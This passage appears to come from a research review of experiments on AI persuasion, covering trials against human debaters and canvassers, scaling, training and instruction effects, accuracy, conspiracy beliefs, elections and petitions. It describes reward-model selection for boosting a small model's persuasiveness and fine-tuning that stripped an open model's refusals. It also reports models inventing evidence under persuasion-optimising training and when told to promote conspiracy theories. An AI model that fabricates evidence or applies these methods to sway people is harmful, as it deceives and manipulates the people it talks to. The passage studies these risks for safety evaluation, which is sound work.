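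To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a restricted version of the AI to the second experiment. It had to wait about 92 seconds before each message and keep to about 51 words, roughly what the debaters had managed. The delay was easy to impose. The word limit was harder, because some models kept overshooting it and others undershot. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, calculated to bring its average into line by the end:

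- New target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

If the goal is an average of 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the data, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

With these limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one. Because both versions used the same models and participants were randomly assigned between them, this is strong evidence that most of the AI's advantage came from how much and how fast it wrote.

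#### More facts in the same time

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words worked because they carried more information. The restricted AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

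Participants' own ratings support this. The limits on the AI lowered scores by about 12 points each for the strength of its arguments and for how much participants had learned. They also lowered scores for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation by between 6 and 7 points, but raised the AI's score for seeming human.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that speed and length matter. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. The restrictions also made people wait a minute and a half for each short message, and people enjoyed the conversation less, which may have made them harder to persuade. The number of claims also does not fully explain the results, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Something about the debaters' messages must have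 made up the difference. Results from two survey experiments with 19,145 participants (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also conflict with the earlier finding that telling a model to supply information makes it more persuasive.

Fact-checkable claims can also be false. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation came about 23 seconds apart, so few participants can have had time to check them. Supplying evidence is central to what El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion, but evidence that comes faster than a reader can weigh it may persuade partly by making the case seem overwhelming. The trial cannot show how much of the effect came from good reasons and how much from the number of them.

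#### What "superhuman" means in this trial

The models were superhuman in one fairly ordinary way, in that they gave readers more information per minute than any human can type. Nothing in the results suggests a new psychological power, such as an ability to find the one phrase that will persuade a particular person. A model with that ability should have kept some of its lead when it had to write short messages slowly.

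AI's advantage in text chat is still real, and people are unlikely to close the gap with practice because nobody can write 294 words in under a second. Even the restricted AI tied with champion debaters who had weeks of notice and 16 hours of paid preparation, and an organisation can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But if the lead comes from speed, it should shrink where speed is of little use, such as in spoken conversation, where an AI gains nothing by talking faster than the other person can follow. This is a prediction, since Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

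### Donations to Save the Children

A model that is good at changing opinions may be less good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that the fact-heavy conversations that change attitudes most were less effective at producing political action. The fourth experiment in the trial therefore involved money.

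The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from the British firm Appco and chose a charity the firm knew well, Save the Children. Appco's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, typically for about ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group had a non-political chat before making the same choice. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes. The researchers told Claude to focus on what a donation achieves in practice, a strategy taken from the earlier work on political action.

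In the revised analysis of November 2026, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group, or about 21p more each. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points, 14.7 points less than Claude did. The corresponding figures in the paper's June version were smaller, at 17.2, 6.4 and 10.8 points. In that version, the share of people who gave something was 6 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

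Hackenburg and colleagues originally described the AI as "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers. The difference in pence is a safer figure than the multiple, because in the June analysis the confidence interval for the canvassers' own effect ran from 0 to 12.8 points. At the top of that range, Claude would have been less than one and a half times as effective as the canvassers, and near the bottom the multiple would be so large that it would mean very little. Claude's lead over the canvassers was clear, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 points.

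Participants also rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as helping someone form a concrete plan to donate or moving from a small commitment to a larger one. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, though its instructions mentioned only one. Claude may have used all seven better, or people who had enjoyed the conversation or just given money may have rated their partner higher on everything. Claude also scored higher on each of the 14 questions behind the ratings, as would be expected if a good overall impression raised every score.

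Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, argues that the experiment "overstates its own results substantially", because it concerned fractions of a pound. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect. Participants were deciding what to do with a bonus they had just received from the researchers, whereas the Appco team's earlier donors had given an average of about £36 each. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the stakes were low, and say that results may differ for large or recurring donations or for votes. The experiment does show that the AI's lead extended beyond questionnaires to decisions about real money.

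### What remained after five to ten months

When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, the human persuaders' effect on policy opinions had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the AI's from 12.9 to 1.9. The researchers detected no remaining effect on donations. People who answer a second survey months later may differ from those who don't.

The AI kept about 15% of its original effect and the humans about 5%. By subtraction, the AI's lead over the humans fell from 5.6 points to 1.5. This should reassure anyone who fears that a single conversation with a chatbot could permanently change a person's politics. It is less reassuring about decisions that people make on the spot and cannot easily reverse, such as sending money to a stranger, because the effect needs to last only until the decision. No participant in the trial discussed the same policy issue twice, so it is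 unknown whether weekly chatbot conversations about the same issue could sustain the effect.

### How far the results apply outside the trial

The participants had agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models are very persuasive in experiments but thinks winning someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree. They say that 14 minutes of sustained typing would be difficult to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's lead in experiments has not shown up in the world at all.

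The text format may have favoured the AI, because a canvasser on a doorstep can use their face and voice and can see when a listener is losing interest. The researchers concede that humans might do better by audio, by video or in person, but they doubt the difference would be large. They cite one study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing, and another in which skilled, non-judgmental listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of a video call. These studies make it seem less likely that a face-to-face trial would reverse the result, but they don't rule it out, because neither compared humans with AI.

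All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, as canvassers usually are. Participants in the donation experiment found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but those conversations lasted ten minutes, and much of the influence that people have on each other comes from friends, relatives and colleagues who have earned their trust over years. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what whole groups believe. Using that definition, and giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments, Linch puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional.

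Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a machine. If people learned to dismiss arguments they recognised as AI-generated, AI's advantage could shrink. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak so far, because an earlier experiment found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But labelling a written message is a milder test than telling people throughout a conversation that they are talking to a machine instructed to change their minds.

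## Experiments on what makes a model more persuasive

The 2026 trial measured how persuasive six existing models were. Whether later models will be more dangerous depends partly on what makes a model persuasive. If it is mainly size, persuasive ability should grow as companies build bigger models, and only the few companies that can afford the biggest will have the most persuasive ones. If it is cheap training methods or well-chosen instructions, small groups could have highly persuasive models too.

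*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested these possibilities between December 2024 and May 2025. It gives a total of 76,977 participants, all UK adults, but a summary of the version published in *Science* gives 42,357, which suggests that many people took part more than once. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the personal information it received to estimate the effect of each.

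The average persuasive effect in this "Levers study" was 9.4 points. The table shows how much each change added. Open models, such as Meta's Llama, are models that anyone can download and modify.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model picking the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picking the replies of commercial models | 0.63 |
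| Instruction to supply information | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |

A month after the first experiment, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% of the original effect on one set of issues and 42% on another. In the 2026 trial, about 15% remained after five to ten months, so the effects seem to fade over months.

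### Returns to scale

The models in the Levers study ranged from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which took more than 10,000 times as much computing power to train. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). This is a logarithmic relationship, in which equal gains in persuasion require computing power to multiply again and again:

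- Gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing power)
- Ten times the computing power: 1.59 × 1 = 1.6 points
- A hundred times: 1.59 × 2 = 3.2 points
- Computing power needed to gain 10 points: 10^(10 ÷ 1.59) = about 2 million times as much

The clearest evidence for this trend comes from the open models, because the researchers gave them all the same conversational training. Within that group, the gain was 1.83 points for each tenfold increase. The commercial models showed no reliable trend (0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). Companies train them in different ways and keep their methods secret, and the researchers had to rely on outside estimates of their size.

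The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger. When the researchers compared it directly with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, it was 3.5 points more persuasive. The two versions are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from raw text. An ordinary update therefore increased persuasiveness by more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power, and a forecast based on size alone would miss such an increase.

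Model size matters even less for single messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) used 24 models to generate 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come entirely from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both reliably has little left to gain.

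The two results are compatible because a model in a conversation can use extra knowledge to answer objections and bring up new evidence, which a short message leaves little room for. In the Levers study, a straight line on the logarithmic scale predicted the results at least as well as a curve that could flatten out at large sizes. So the plateau for single messages does not show that persuasiveness also plateaus in conversation.

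General ability is also a poor guide to persuasive ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from four companies on immigration and the minimum wage. Claude was generally the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. Yet xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when it released the model in July 2025. That was about double the score of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier.

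### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output.

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade participants, along with each participant's change of opinion.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, at any point in a discussion, how persuasive a given reply would be.
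3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The method does not change the persuading model. The model writes several answers, and a separate system that is better at judging persuasiveness chooses one.

When a reward model chose among its drafts, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A small model can evidently write persuasive replies, but not consistently, and the selection removes the weaker ones. Commercial models gained much less. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from.

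However, the small model relied on the reward model to do this, and that was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could refuse to let a propagandist do the same. If it did, the propagandist would need to use an open model as the reward model, which the study did not test.

Collecting the conversations is a second obstacle, because each one requires measuring a real person's opinion before and after. At the £12 an hour that participants earned in the 2026 trial, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost roughly £100,000. That would put off most hobbyists but not a political party, a large company or a government. The UK AI Security Institute has withheld most transcripts of the 2026 trial, partly because, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, others could use transcripts marked with each person's change of opinion to train persuasive models.

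#### Imitating successful arguments

A simpler method is to train a model to imitate successful examples. In the Levers study, training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a different result with written texts in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first on conspiracy websites and then on the arguments Anthropic had collected for its 2024 comparison. In an experiment with 835 Americans, the second stage raised the average change of opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, while neutral texts produced a change of 0.06.

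This does not overturn the Levers result. The improvement was measured against a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so some of it may have come from relearning how to write a normal argument. In the same experiment, GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with most other studies. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister the experiment. A further stage of training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments made no detectable difference.

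### Personal information about the listener

A common fear is that AI will tailor its arguments to what it knows about each person. The Levers study tested three ways of doing this. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial rating and written explanation of it, trained others on personal data (including age, gender, education, party and trust in AI), and gave such data to the reward model. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

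Other results are mixed, as Akbulut and colleagues note. After correcting their analysis of the GPT-4 debates, Salvi and colleagues could not establish a benefit from personal data. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a persuader with bad data may do better with a generic appeal.

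Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated messages that matched their politics as more persuasive. But the match had a small effect on how much they would donate to the politician behind the message, about $2 out of $100 for a typical difference in ideology. Similarly, in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changes in a chatbot's personality and emotional language affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

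Conversation may also make a personal profile less valuable. Someone arguing with a chatbot soon explains what they think and why, and the model can respond to that without a profile. But the profiles in the Levers study were thin. A model with access to years of someone's private messages would know far more than their age and party, and the study offers little evidence about what it could do with that knowledge.

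### Telling a model to supply facts

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective one told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. The second most effective beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points. Two techniques with a good reputation among political scientists did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

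Models tended to be more persuasive when given instructions that led them to make more fact-checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. On this basis, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, and in a 2026 trial they found that it could.

But supplying facts is not the best strategy for every model. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to provide information and found no overall benefit. They measured the share of people who took the model's side, compared with a control group.

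| Model | Plain instruction (points) | Information instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as contact their representative, and people's opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. That does not prove the appeals worked, since GPT-5 may have made them mostly to people who were already changing their minds.

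A safety test of GPT-5 that used only the information instruction, the best choice according to the Levers study, would have measured about half of the model's persuasive effect. Evaluators need to try several instructions on each new model, because someone who wants to misuse the model can do the same.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

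| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The information instruction similarly reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Conversations using these combinations contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

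The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a mild test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2024 comparison, arguments were most persuasive when the model was allowed to invent facts. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers another explanation for the Levers result: a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

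Listeners do little to penalize a model for inaccuracy. In the 2026 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

#### Newer models and harder training

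The trade-off may be weakening. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the information instruction from the Levers study to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and had it talk with 1,500 British adults. The model made nearly three times as many claims per message as the average in the Levers study, and 95.7% of them were accurate. Among people who saw no disclosure about the chatbot, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. That figure is not adjusted for any change in a control group, and the researchers chose issues on which people had already proved easy to persuade. Still, the result shows that large shifts are possible with mostly accurate claims.

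The same experiment tested whether warnings help. Telling people throughout the conversation that they were talking to an AI made no meaningful difference, since nearly everyone had realised this anyway. Showing them the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, cut the shift to 6.3 points.

Training a model only to persuade may also teach it to invent evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small Qwen models to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score depended almost entirely on how far the prosecutor shifted the opinion of a juror, played by another language model. Before training, the two prosecutors raised a sceptical juror's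 estimate of the chance of conviction from 10% to between 47% and 59%. After 100 rounds of training, they raised it to 96%. They also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one before training.

Some of the inventions were honest mistakes, in that the models did not recognise them as false when asked. Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by instructing the models to use acceptable tactics and penalising other tactics during training. No humans took part, so the jump to 96% is weak evidence of how persuasive such a model would be to people. The growth in invented evidence is more worrying, because human listeners in the 2026 trial were also poor at spotting false claims.

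### What to expect from future models

None of these experiments points to a runaway increase in persuasive power. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points across all eight instructions, and the six models in the 2026 trial averaged about 13 points with the information instruction. The increase is small, though the comparison is loose because the issues differed. By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite figures showing that the best score on a test of research-level mathematics rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025, although opinions have less room to move than test scores.

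No one has found a limit on how far models can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some theories of communication predict hard limits, but their experiments did not reach one. Their reward model only chose between replies written under the same instructions, so they regard its benefit as a minimum. They did not use reinforcement learning on the persuading models, and they stopped each conversation after ten turns. A company with a popular chatbot could collect far more conversations and train on them more intensively, so the next large increase in persuasiveness could come from a change in training that outsiders know nothing about.

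It would also be difficult to keep this ability within a few companies. Safeguards on the largest commercial models do not affect a small open model that people have already downloaded, and the small model's own safeguards are easy to remove. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a copy of Llama that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. This copy still refused to make texts more persuasive, but training it on conspiracy websites was enough to end the refusals.

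Leading companies would probably keep some advantage. By the time the small Llama model had caught up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI had released a version that was 3.5 points more persuasive. But mass fraud and propaganda don't require the most persuasive model, so that lead would do little to prevent them.

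## Experiments on conspiracy beliefs, votes, purchases and political action

A conspiracy theory can be harder to give up than an opinion about the state pension age, because believers may have built friendships and a view of the world around it. Psychologists often treat such beliefs as the standard example of resistance to evidence. Researchers have used conspiracy theories to test whether AI can change beliefs that people are attached to, and petitions and donations to test whether it can change what people do. AI has done both to some extent, but the approach that changes the most minds differs from the one that gets the most people to act.

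### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants first described the theory in their own words and the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who leaned towards believing it.

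A computer then assigned 60% of the participants to a conversation with the model, which had their reasons and rating and tried to argue them out of the theory. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Among participants who had discussed their theory, belief fell by about a fifth. In the first experiment, 27% of these participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most people who discussed their theory were therefore less sure of it afterwards but still leaned towards it.

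The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant drift back toward their original beliefs. About 14% did not answer, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Changes in political opinion fade much faster. In the Levers study, only about 40% of the effect remained after one month. This may be because people keep hearing good arguments on both sides of a policy, whereas someone who learns that a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may never come across a reason to believe it again.

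The model moved people less when the theory was important to their worldview. Among those who gave it the highest importance, the effect was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. By contrast, *Dialogues on Democracy*, which tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud, found that the most convinced moved the most, though their belief also had the most room to fall. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, reduced beliefs that have deep ties to religious and ethnic prejudice. Costello, Pennycook and Rand still caution that active members of conspiracy groups may be harder to persuade.

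The main finding of the 2024 study looks secure, though some of its figures will change slightly. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still show belief falling by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

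### Talking people into them

A professional fact-checker rated 127 of a sample of 128 claims by GPT-4 Turbo as true, so people could have changed their minds because the evidence was good. If so, a model arguing for a falsehood should be less persuasive.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Choosing undecided people made the comparison fair, because their belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

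The table shows the average before-and-after change in belief. There was no control group, but beliefs barely changed in the control groups of the 2024 experiments.

| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
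| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

In one conversation, a participant started 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, that confidence fell to 10%.

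#### Whether truth has an advantage

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o moved people towards a conspiracy theory about as far, on average, as it moved them away from one. Participants in both rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting the theory, and in the first they also came away trusting AI slightly more. Costello and colleagues suggest that people respond to anything that looks like a fact because they cannot check claims in the middle of a conversation. That fits the 2026 trial with debaters and canvassers, in which accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

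Accurate arguments did better on some other measures. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Misleading conversations tended to leave people thinking the theory might have some truth to it, while accurate ones led a minority to abandon it.

Corrections also worked. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people who had talked to the unsafeguarded model believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But the researchers corrected everyone immediately and told participants that the AI had misled them, whereas someone misled by a real propaganda bot may never find out.

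People were also reluctant to share theories that the models had persuaded them to believe. The fourth experiment asked participants to write a mock social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who said they would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Sharing a dubious claim can damage a person's reputation more than privately believing it. The experiment measured only stated intentions, because the researchers could not ethically encourage people to spread conspiracy theories.

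#### What a truthful model can still do

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds but barely changed its ability to debunk them. The model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as without the instruction.

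The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out the ordinary explanation. Fact-checkers who examine each claim separately would find little wrong, so a model could score well on accuracy and still leave people believing something false.

Models also differed in how often they complied with instructions to mislead. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave all four models permission to invent evidence. Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for the theory in at least 88% of the conversations that called for it, and between 41% (Claude) and 89% (Gemini) of their claims were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied only 21% of the time. It usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. A company can therefore build a capable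 model that mostly refuses this task, though this does little to stop a propagandist who can switch to another model.

Of the three models that complied, Claude produced the fewest lies and was at least as persuasive as the other two, which is further evidence that persuasion does not depend on fabrication. All the participants were undecided, so the experiments do not show that AI can turn a confident sceptic into a believer.

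### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short conversation with an AI model could change people's preferences between presidential candidates, even though people already hear a great deal about the candidates and their preferences are often part of their identity. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. They told the model to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the participant's views (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

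| Vote | Participants | Shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Kamala Harris; 2.3 towards Donald Trump |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | about 1,500 | up to about 10 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | about 2,100 | up to about 10 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, 2024 | about 500 | larger than in any of the three elections |

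The American figures, which Czarnek gave to Science in Poland, are for people who initially leaned towards the other candidate. They are roughly four times the measured effect of traditional political advertising. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that a couple of points is "not a huge effect".

In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand says the shifts were larger in Canada and Poland than in the US because Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, since few voters can have spent years hearing arguments about legalising psychedelics. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, it should have the most influence in local votes, obscure referendums and races with little-known candidates, which journalists also scrutinise least.

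Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the 3.9-point effect, or 1.3 points, remained more than a month later. A single conversation in the summer would therefore do little for a candidate in November, though one in the week before the election could matter more. However, the study measured stated preferences, and researchers can't observe how people vote in a secret ballot. A campaign would also have to pay to reach people.

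The models relied on facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks, and they were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but Lin and colleagues report that in all three countries, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the other side, though nobody had asked them to. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful made it less able to spread conspiracy theories, but such an instruction evidently does not guarantee equal accuracy on both sides of an election.

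### Petitions and donations

The largest study of AI and political behaviour described here is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, in which Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants spent about seven minutes talking to a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The researchers counted people as signing only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked about a neutral subject, such as recycling, and was then given the same chance to sign.

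The conversations raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects match, and often exceed, those in published experiments with face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although those studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

Effects on money were smaller. People who had talked to the persuasive model gave the organisation 8p more of their bonus, or 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4. In the second experiment, people who had talked to the model were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation rather than elsewhere. Participants in the first experiment could also raise money by clicking repeatedly on the screen. Talking to the model made them click slightly more, but that result depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

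#### Attitudes and actions did not go together

The researchers also asked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of conversation, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

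AI increased both support for the petitions and the number of signatures, but a model or strategy's effect on attitudes did not help predict its effect on action. This result concerns differences between methods of persuasion, not between individuals.

The correlations alone are weak evidence. With only eight strategies, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight also increased signing by fairly similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, so there was little variation that attitudes could account for.

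The results for the fact-heavy strategy are more convincing. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act did better (21.2), as did leading them from small commitments to larger ones (20.6). A model that could combine all the strategies did best (23.7). Similarly, in the versions where participants said they learned more, their attitudes changed more, but they were no more likely to sign.

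The likely explanation is that the AI affected different people in different ways. Attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Existing supporters already agreed, so they needed a push to act rather than facts. Much of the effect on signing may have come simply from being urged to sign for seven minutes.

For this reason, the attitude experiments may not predict behaviour well. The elite debaters, for instance, lost to AI at changing people's ratings, but with a different method they might have matched it at getting people to act. The AI also beat canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, but a safety test that measures only attitudes could still miss a model that is unusually good at mobilising people.

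### Selling products

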